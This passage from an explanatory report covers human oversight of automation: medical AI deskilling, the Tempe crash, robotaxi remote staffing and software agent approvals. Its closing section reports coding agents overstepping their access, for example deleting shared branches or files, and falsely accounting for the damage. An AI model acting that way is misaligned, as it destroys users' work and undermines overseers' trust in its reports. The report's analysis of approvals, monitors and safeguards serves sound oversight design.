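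According to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, the study covered four Polish centres and 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 examinations from before the centres introduced AI with 648 done without AI afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later examinations.

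This was an observational study, so other changes between the two periods, such as in the patients or the workload, may explain part of the drop. The study ran only from September 2021 to March 2022, which seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to the software pointing things out and searched less carefully without it. That habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the effect on patients is the same until it is reversed.

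The effect may not be universal. Other researchers, publishing in September 2025, found that doctors' detection without AI held steady after they began using detection software. A hospital can check for the effect in its own staff by recording how well they work without the tool before introducing it and continuing to check afterwards.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo SUV, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The road was dry and lit. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the operator had been on the road for about 19 minutes.

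The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account, adds that the system kept restarting its tracking of her, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary object, but it abandoned the plan when it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course.

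Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. It alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 mph, a car travels less than 4 metres in that time. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have served as a backup, but both it and Volvo's function for detecting whether the driver was alert were switched off whenever the computer drove.

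That left only the operator to brake in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She was watching a video, according to Fortune (2019). Someone watching the road might well have prevented the crash. At 40 mph, a car travels 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and needs about 32 metres to stop at a deceleration of 5 m/s². A driver who saw the woman as early as the sensors did would have had almost four seconds to start braking.

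Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the operators in each test car from two to one, Fortune reports. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. A second operator could have noticed that the first wasn't watching, and a system using the interior camera could have noticed too and warned her. Prosecutors later charged the operator, who had plainly neglected her job. But Uber had given one person a task people are known to do badly, removed the automatic protection, and had no effective way to notice in time that she had stopped doing it.

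### Attention monitoring

Cars with driver assistance at SAE level 2 have the same kind of supervisor, and regulators now require the car to check on them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) acknowledges that drivers are likely to supervise less as a system gets better. The car must therefore monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether their eyes are on the road, the mirrors or another area relevant to driving. Looking at the dashboard does not count. If the driver keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h, the car must respond by these times at the latest:

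| Time looking away | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Tells the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Gives a stronger warning that includes sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tells the driver to take over steering, or both steering and speed, immediately |
| 18 s | Starts to bring itself to a safe stop |

If a driver takes their hands off the wheel, the car must warn them after 5 seconds, or after 10 if it can confirm that they are still watching the road. Manufacturers may set an earlier warning. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres in 5 seconds and 650 metres in 18. If the car has to begin an emergency stop more than once because the driver isn't responding, it must block the assistance for the rest of the trip.

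A monitor like this should catch a driver who looks down at a phone for a long time, as the operator in Tempe did. It is less certain to catch one who keeps glancing up from the phone. The regulation allows a car to treat a driver as attentive again after looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. Someone who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.9 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds would be watching the road about 4 percent of the time. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy for such repeated glances, for example requiring a longer look at the road, but leaves the details to them.

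The more basic objection is that monitoring a face does not measure understanding. The regulation itself states that current systems cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere. Casner's pilots were at the controls in a test of their flying, and their thoughts still wandered for a fifth of the time on autopilot. Monitoring also does not build or maintain skill. A driver can watch the road perfectly and still not know what to do when the steering assistance cuts out on a bend.

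It is unclear how large the problem is in ordinary use. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed, with only some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road. Monitoring also has drawbacks. It puts a camera on the driver, and if it often warns people who are checking a junction, they will learn to ignore it. Some may also start to rely on the warning to tell them when to look up. Monitoring is still worth having because it catches the most obvious lapses cheaply, but a manufacturer should not present it as proof that the driver is ready to take over.

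### Practice by hand and in a simulator

The direct remedy for fading skills is practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. Some airlines encourage pilots to turn off the autopilot and other automation now and then, according to Inside Science. Casner and colleagues also recommend practicing without the guidance bars, since a pilot who flies by hand but only follows the bars probably doesn't get enough practice reading the instruments.

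When people practise by doing the work manually, passengers or patients bear the risk, and they get a worse service if the automation is better than the person. Practising in calm conditions reduces that risk but teaches little about emergencies. Manual work is therefore best for keeping up ordinary skills, and people need a simulator to practise for rare failures.

The armed forces have long had this problem, because soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real. According to MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), system developers have struggled for decades to find the cheapest way to maintain such skills.

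A simulator does not always have to be expensive. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that learning fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that practice on an ordinary computer may be enough to maintain mental skills such as navigation.

What people practise matters more than the hardware. In the 747 study, pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the failures no better than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. Trainers should therefore vary the fault, introduce it without notice, and sometimes leave out the alarm that would normally identify it.

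No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies as well. One such strategy is to compare a suspicious reading with an independent source. When the researchers made one altimeter faulty, five pilots did not check the others, and all five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who did check also strayed that far, so checking helps, but pilots still need to know what to do next.

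The right interval depends on the skill. The 1971 experiment suggests that an annual session is too infrequent for procedures and diagnosis. Casner and colleagues note that US rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly alone in good visibility, but the right to fly on instruments, which takes more mental work, lapses after six months.

### Shorter shifts

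Bainbridge's half-hour limit is a reason to rotate people who watch for rare events. Rotation may help with vigilance, but each person taking over needs time to understand what is going on. If each person watches alongside a colleague for 15 minutes before taking charge for 30, the employer pays for 45 minutes of work to get 30 minutes of cover, not counting breaks.

The half-hour figure comes from laboratory work on monotonous displays, and a busier job may allow longer watches. Shorter watches are not necessarily safe either, since the Tempe operator had been driving for only 19 minutes. Rotation is most useful when people can spend the time between watches on related work that keeps them informed, such as planning or reviewing recent incidents.

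### Giving the person an active task

People usually stay more alert when their job requires them to do something. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared two ways of dividing a simulated military pilot's work between person and computer. Participants responded faster on a separate monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but left them the decision to fire than when everything was automated. This agrees with the 2014 meta-analysis, which suggests that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing actions.

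However, the task has to be real. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make or to settle borderline cases. The workshops were small and studied people's experience, so they do not show which approach catches the most errors. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

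In the triage example, the hospital could have nurses assess one patient in five before the software shows them the model's score. If a full assessment takes five minutes and checking the model's proposal takes two, the average time per patient rises from 2 minutes to 2.6, which matters on a busy evening. But the nurses keep practising the work they would have to do if the model failed, and they form their own judgement before the model can influence it. The hospital also gets a running record of how well they manage without the model. If their performance starts to decline, the hospital can arrange more practice before it has to rely on manual triage.

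## Staff a remote backstop for many systems

Robotaxis have no driver, so companies use one remote team to support the whole fleet. This takes much less labour than putting a driver in every car because few cars need help at any one moment. But when something goes wrong across a city, many cars need the same people at once.

### Three forms of remote help

Remote staff can advise a car, drive it from a distance, or send someone to it.

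A driverless vehicle that requests advice from remote staff stays in control of its driving. It might request help with whether a road is closed or how to get around an obstacle, and it may reject the answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described this arrangement to US Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. Waymo described a similar arrangement in its letter to Markey. Its staff answer one car's request, on average within seconds, then return to a pool to wait for the next. They do not watch the cars continuously. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits and usually solves it before anyone replies.

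In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for a car in a bad position, so that nobody has to wait for an employee or firefighter to move it. Tesla's staff can take control only when the car is traveling at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but has used the tool only in training.

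Sending an employee or a tow truck works even when the car has lost power or its connection. But it is the slowest form of help, and the employee or truck has to get through the same traffic as everyone else.

Transmission delay matters far more for remote driving than for advice. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. This is acceptable for advice because the car keeps monitoring the road and can reject an answer that no longer fits. A remote driver, however, sees where the car was a moment ago. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla did not disclose its own delay.

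The car's ability to reject remote advice is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote employee and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but if it requested help because it couldn't interpret its sensor data, it has little to check the answer against. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the car and its remote assistant should be judged by whether they are acceptably safe together.

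### Tesla's collisions under remote control

By September 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA five collisions involving robotaxis under remote control. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes the crashes, based on an analysis by the news site Electrek.

| Date | Place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | The safety operator on board could not get the car moving; the remote operator turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
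| January 2026 | Austin | The remote operator took over to help with navigation, and the car hit a construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | The car hit a tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026 | Dallas | The car moved forward between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and hit the SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | The car drove through an alley between a utility pole and a rubbish container, and hit the container | 1 mph |

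The two August collisions damaged only property, and neither car had passengers. Delay probably did not cause the Dallas collision, since a car at 0.4 mph moves about 5 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. The operator may have been unable to judge the gap through the cameras. The two fastest collisions happened below 10 mph, so Tesla's speed limit would not have prevented them, although it does limit the damage.

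Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a collision rate from these five cases, because the company does not disclose how often its staff take control. The rate would be one in 20 if they had intervened 100 times, but one in 2,000 if they had intervened 10,000 times. The fleet had only 59 cars in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), but this does not show how often staff intervened, because one car could need help many times a day.

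Even with the total, comparing the operators with ordinary drivers would be unfair, because the operators get cars that are already stuck in awkward places. It would be better to compare them with employees who go to similar cars and drive them out by hand. Waymo's record doesn't help here, because Waymo does no remote driving. All seven companies also refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene, so the public cannot calculate how often bad advice causes trouble.

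### The San Francisco blackout hour by hour

The blackout on 20 December 2025 took several hours to overwhelm Waymo's remote staff. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reports that some traffic lights were dark by noon and that its cars coped for the first few hours. At around 3 p.m. it began to recall cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above the usual level, and cars that had asked for confirmation at dark junctions stood waiting for it. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

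Waymo later told a City Hall hearing that it had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic (The Voice of San Francisco).

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is nearly two stops per car, though some reports mistakenly described more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some of the stops were in ordinary congestion rather than at dark signals. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

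Most of the stops were therefore temporary, but a few minutes can matter a great deal when an ambulance is waiting. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the city's transport agency, describes three cases from fire department records:

- Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.
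- A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55.
- A Waymo car blocked a crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city had sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area. A dispatcher called at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Waymo's hotline for first responders was as overloaded as its advice desk. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor himself texted Waymo about the blocked fire crew, and he sent five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

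The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, because its staff were too busy to record every incident. Seven of the incidents blocked public transport, including one that made a vehicle 41 minutes late.

Fast Company later examined hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. GSMinfo, summarizing that investigation, reports that six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. The records also show that cities had trouble with the cars on ordinary days. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support.

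The blackout followed an earlier warning. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

Since the blackout, Waymo has added an internal alert for a sudden rise in queries from its cars about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer queries. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo has also given hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems. At the hearing, however, the company would not say how many remote staff it has per car or when it would have more capacity.

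### The staffing sum

The average number of people a fleet keeps busy is

people busy = cars × minutes per request / minutes between requests

If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 needs one minute of a person's help every two hours, the fleet keeps about 8 people busy. If each needs three minutes of help every ten minutes, it keeps 300 busy. That is close to the ratio of one remote operator for every three cars that, according to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required before they loosened the rule.

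Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road, each could get an average of at most 1.4 minutes of help an hour. Human Progress takes the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is a fair conclusion about an ordinary day, but the ratio leaves little spare capacity for a day when many more cars need help.

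Eight people would not be enough for the first invented fleet even on an ordinary day, because requests sometimes bunch up by chance. Erlang C, a standard formula for telephone queues, estimates how often callers wait if calls arrive at random and vary in length. By this formula, about 76 percent of requests would wait with 9 people on duty, 18 percent with 12, and 3 percent with 15. A few extra people therefore greatly reduce the share of requests that wait, as long as one car's request does not make another's more likely.

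A blackout breaks that condition. Suppose 15 people are on duty and 300 of the 1,000 cars are in an area where the lights fail. The other 700 cars keep about 6 people busy, which leaves 9 for the blackout. Each car there drives for 10 minutes before it meets a junction it has to ask about, and each answer takes 1 minute. Nine people can give nine answers a minute, so each of the 300 cars gets one about every 33 minutes. It spends 10 of those minutes driving, 1 with a person and 22 waiting. At any moment, about 200 cars are standing in the road.

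The company would need at least 33 people to prevent this queue, more than twice the number on duty. One such evening would hardly change the average for the year.

### Design for the day when every car asks

Marking a region as blacked out reduces the number of questions that cars send to people. If it allowed the invented cars to settle nine out of ten of those junctions alone, the 300 cars would keep 3 people busy instead of 27, but nobody would check those nine decisions. A person had presumably confirmed some of the 7,000 or more crossings that Waymo's cars made at dark signals that day, so the total does not show how well the cars do unaided.

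**Spare staff.** Zoox's letter to Markey says the company tracks how busy its remote staff are and can call in more people or transfer work to another centre. A second centre helps when the first has a fire drill, but less when both are full. Extra staff need time to log in, so the company has to call them early. Waymo's new alert responds to a rise in questions, but an alert based on the dark traffic signals could have come up to five hours before the overload.

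Staff should first answer the requests where waiting does the most harm, because this makes the best use of their time. If they answer in order of arrival, a car blocking an ambulance may wait behind 200 cars at quiet junctions. The car may not detect the ambulance behind it, but emergency dispatchers know it is there, so they need a separate line with its own staff and a way to move a car up the queue. San Francisco also wanted its messages about which areas to avoid sent straight to Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing.

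**A vehicle needs a safe state it can reach without help.** Aurora requires that a truck remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars had no such fallback at the dark junctions and waited there until a person replied. A car should ask for help while it still has alternatives, and stop waiting after a set time. At 25 mph it covers about 110 metres in 10 seconds. If it asks 150 metres before a junction, it can wait 10 seconds for an answer and still have about 40 metres in which to pull over or turn off, if the street has a place to do so.

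**Limits on fleet size.** In the invented blackout, the nine available people could serve about 100 cars without a lasting queue, so the company should withdraw the other 200, and it has to do so early. In San Francisco, reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, probably because the cars still had to cross dark junctions to get off the streets. Zoox says it will reduce the number of available robotaxis when its remote staff are too busy.

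Companies and cities disagree about whether regulators should impose such limits. SFMTA wants California to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to make companies test them with local agencies. Reuters reported that Koopman and Missy Cummings, the former government safety adviser, want additional permits for fleets above a certain size. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue requiring new rules, since it had already identified improvements. The city has the better argument, because Waymo had an earlier warning in June and its improvements have not yet been tested in a comparable emergency with a fleet that, according to GSMinfo, now exceeds 4,000 cars.

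### When the connection is lost

A car gets no answer if the remote team is overloaded or the phone network is down. The same time limit can cover both cases, but a lost connection also prevents the company from recalling its cars or telling them that a region is blacked out, so the car must already have its instructions on board. Waymo, Zoox and Aurora all say their vehicles can reach a safe stop without remote help, unlike the robotaxis in Wuhan, which reportedly stopped in their lanes.

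Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can pull over without advice. A car may have requested help because roadworks have blocked every path it can find. The designer should therefore test what the car does when each kind of request gets no reply. The test should include hundreds of cars looking for a place to stop at the same time, as well as the moment when the network returns, because they may all send requests at once. Having the cars reconnect in small groups would spread the load.

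Remote driving needs a stricter rule, because a car that loses its link also loses its driver. Tesla's cars check the quality of the connection before they accept commands, but the connection can still fail a second later. A car should therefore receive a new command several times a second and brake if none arrives. If it waits half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², it will travel another 4.7 metres from 10 mph, but only about half a metre from 2 mph. This is why the speed should stay close to walking pace in a tight space.

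### What the rules require of remote staff

Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance, so companies largely set their own. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work. Waymo retrains its staff every six months and requires them to hold a driving licence, but about half are in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences. Markey's office considers this a risk because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo says it teaches these employees the traffic rules where its cars operate.

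An industry group published voluntary guidance on remote assistance in 2023, and Waymo had an outside auditor check its programme against that guidance. Zoox's letter cites some binding rules, including a training requirement from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the training and reporting conditions attached to its federal exemption. The California commission also collects data on cars that stop for two minutes or more and cannot proceed without outside help, but companies have claimed that these reports are confidential. Waymo disclosed its blackout figures voluntarily.

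KQED reports that AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, gave companies until July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. This would be a great improvement on 53 minutes, but answering quickly doesn't ensure that the company moves the car quickly. The city staff who called about the blocked ambulance asked Waymo to move the car, and 27 minutes later they called again to ask when its crew would arrive. Regulators should therefore also limit how long companies can take to clear the road.

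## Build stops and approvals into software agents

Like a robotaxi company's remote staff, people who supervise software agents can face more requests than they can properly consider. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Most of the evidence so far is about coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

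A coding agent may carry out hundreds of operations in one session, faster than anyone can follow, and it may not recognise that something has gone wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 68 percent of the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11 percent, it gave a false account of events. Among cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved some permanent loss. People probably report the worst cases, so these figures don't measure how often agents do damage, but they are a good reason not to rely on the agent to warn the user when something goes wrong.

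Stopping an agent can also do harm. If someone halts it while it is renaming a program's files, half of them may still have their old names, and the program may no longer run.

### Sort actions by reversibility and reach

For every action an agent can take, the designer should ask whether someone can undo it and how far its effects would spread. For a coding agent, the result might look like this:

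| Reach | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own working copy | Edit a file: let it run | Delete the only copy of a file: make a backup, then let it run |
| Systems that colleagues share | Change a setting in a test database: let it run and notify them | Delete customer records: ask a person |
| Outside the organisation | Reserve a refundable hotel room: let it run up to a spending limit | Publish a report or email a customer: ask a person |

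Some actions should be off limits altogether. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks whatever the rules forbid, then lets through whatever they allow, and sends the rest to a person.

Actions have to be sorted by what they do, because the wording of a command can be misleading. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains. Reading can be irreversible too, since a leaked password can't be taken back. A vague request from the user should not count as permission for something irreversible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their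 own machine.

Designers can often make an agent's actions reversible. An agent can move files to a bin instead of deleting them, or hold emails in an outbox for ten minutes before sending them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command so that the agent can inspect the effects and undo them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less input from the user. This was a small test run by the system's own developers, and YoloFS covers only files.

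### Approvals, backups and limits

Before taking an irreversible action, an agent should request approval in terms a person can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing a plain-language summary, whether the action is reversible, the reason for it, and options to approve, reject or modify it. The request should also state that the agent will wait if nobody answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for agents to resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

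It should also be clear how much a rejection rules out. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete a database table might next ask to empty it.

Backups protect against mistakes that get past stops and approvals. Programmers often rely on Git, a tool that records earlier versions of their code, but Git misses files outside the project and any that the programmer told it to ignore. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. The backup should therefore be kept under an account the agent cannot use, and someone should regularly restore it to a spare machine to check that the backup works and see how long restoring takes. They should also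 know how much work a restore would lose, since going back at noon to a backup from 2 a.m. wipes out ten hours of everyone's work.

Limits on money, time and the number of actions reduce the damage from problems that no single approval would reveal. Suppose an agent rents 50 servers at €2 an hour each and nobody checks on it for 60 hours over a weekend. The bill is €6,000. A cap of €200 would have stopped the agent after two hours. The cloud provider or the company's own software should enforce the cap, so that it works even if the agent fails to track its spending. A warning at 80 percent of the cap gives the agent time to save its results.

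Repeated blocked actions are another useful trigger. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check reviews actions in place of the user. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls a person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software ends the process. This is safe only if the task can be interrupted at any point, so the designer needs to define a clean stop for each task: where the agent may halt, what must be true at that point, and how long it takes to get there.

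### A half-finished database migration

Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes attempted migrations on a production database, the live one that customers depend on. A migration changes how a database stores its information.

An agent at a hypothetical online shop has to split the addresses in 2 million customer records from a single field into separate fields for street, postcode and town. If it deletes each old address as it goes and somebody stops it after 1.2 million records, the old website cannot find those customers' addresses and the new one cannot find the other 800,000. Restoring last night's backup would recover the old addresses but erase today's orders.

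The same job is much safer in five steps:

| Step | State if the agent stops afterwards | Way back | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add empty fields for street, postcode and town | Website works as before | Remove the fields | Nobody |
| 2. Make the website save new addresses in both forms | Website still reads the old form | Undo the change to the website | An engineer, by normal code review |
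| 3. Copy the existing addresses in batches | Some records have both forms; website still reads the old one | Empty the new fields | Nobody, within a time limit |
| 4. Make the website read the new fields | Both forms are complete and up to date | Switch back to the old field | An engineer, after checking a sample |
| 5. Delete the old field | Only the new form remains | Restore from backup, losing later changes | The database's owner |

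Step 3 takes longest, so it needs the most careful stopping rule. The agent copies 10,000 records at a time, and the database treats each batch as a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. At 6 seconds a batch, the 200 batches take 20 minutes. When someone presses stop, the agent finishes its current batch and halts within 6 seconds. A stop control should work whether or not the model responds to it, so if the agent is still running after 10 seconds, the control cuts its connection and the database discards the unfinished batch. The database also records the last completed batch so a person or another agent can continue from there.

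Step 5 is the only step that is hard to reverse. Its approval request could read: "Delete the old address field from 2,000,000 live records? This cannot be undone without losing later changes. The 02:00 backup was restored successfully in a test at 03:10. If nobody replies, the field stays." Keeping the field for another week uses little more than disk space, so the owner has no reason to hurry.

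### The limits of approval prompts

Asking a person to approve every action quickly becomes unworkable. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person spends 20 seconds on each, the review takes 2 hours and 13 minutes. If the person reviews only the irreversible actions, and there are 20 of them, spending 2 minutes on each takes 40 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and real agents may need even fewer approvals. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers were irreversible, which would be about three of the 400. Claude classified those actions, and the share will be higher for an agent whose job is to send emails.

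People who see too many prompts begin to approve them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which refers 500 actions a day to a person can therefore be less safe than one which refers five. The share of dangerous actions a person stops is

share stopped = share referred × share the person catches

If the first system refers every dangerous action but the tired reviewer catches 5 percent, it stops 5 percent of them. If the second refers only 40 percent but the reviewer catches half, it stops 20 percent. (The numbers are again invented.)

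A catch rate of 5 percent is plausible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That alone proves little, since most commands are presumably harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

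The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught 6 that the check had let through. Using both would have stopped 943, so these testers added almost nothing.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers might have been more careful with their own company's database. Even so, 17 percent early in a session is poor, and it suggests that asking less often is not enough if the prompts are still hard to judge. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may often do so because they want something different, not because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans. For a task like the migration, it would make sense to ask a person to approve the five steps at the start and then the final deletion.

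In Anthropic's earlier test, the automatic check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The check ran on another Claude model, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026 but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

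Rules that users write in advance may not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study with 113 participants, Salerno and colleagues found that such rules blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automatic review. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. If a tool turns ten quick approvals into a standing permission, it could keep allowing actions that the person approved only because they were tired.

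### How people supervise agents

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who did not, so warning people about the risks may not change much. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, though people seem unlikely to exaggerate their own carelessness.

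In Anthropic's data on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work done between a user message and the next stop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent ran for more than 45 minutes.

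Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting suggest that people were mostly steering the work. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by Claude being slow or doing too much, at 17 percent. A user who notices that an agent has misunderstood the task may still miss a dangerous command.

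Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of the cases where it stopped, and sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11 percent. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The questions are useful, but they cannot replace a gate on irreversible actions because an overconfident agent may not ask them.

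People had some part in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks done through Anthropic's developer interface, but only 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. Their paper reviews earlier studies and contains no new experiment. Users have to pursue their own goal while following actions and explanations that arrive faster than they can read them, so they resort to shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right because it passes its tests. They also get out of practice, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

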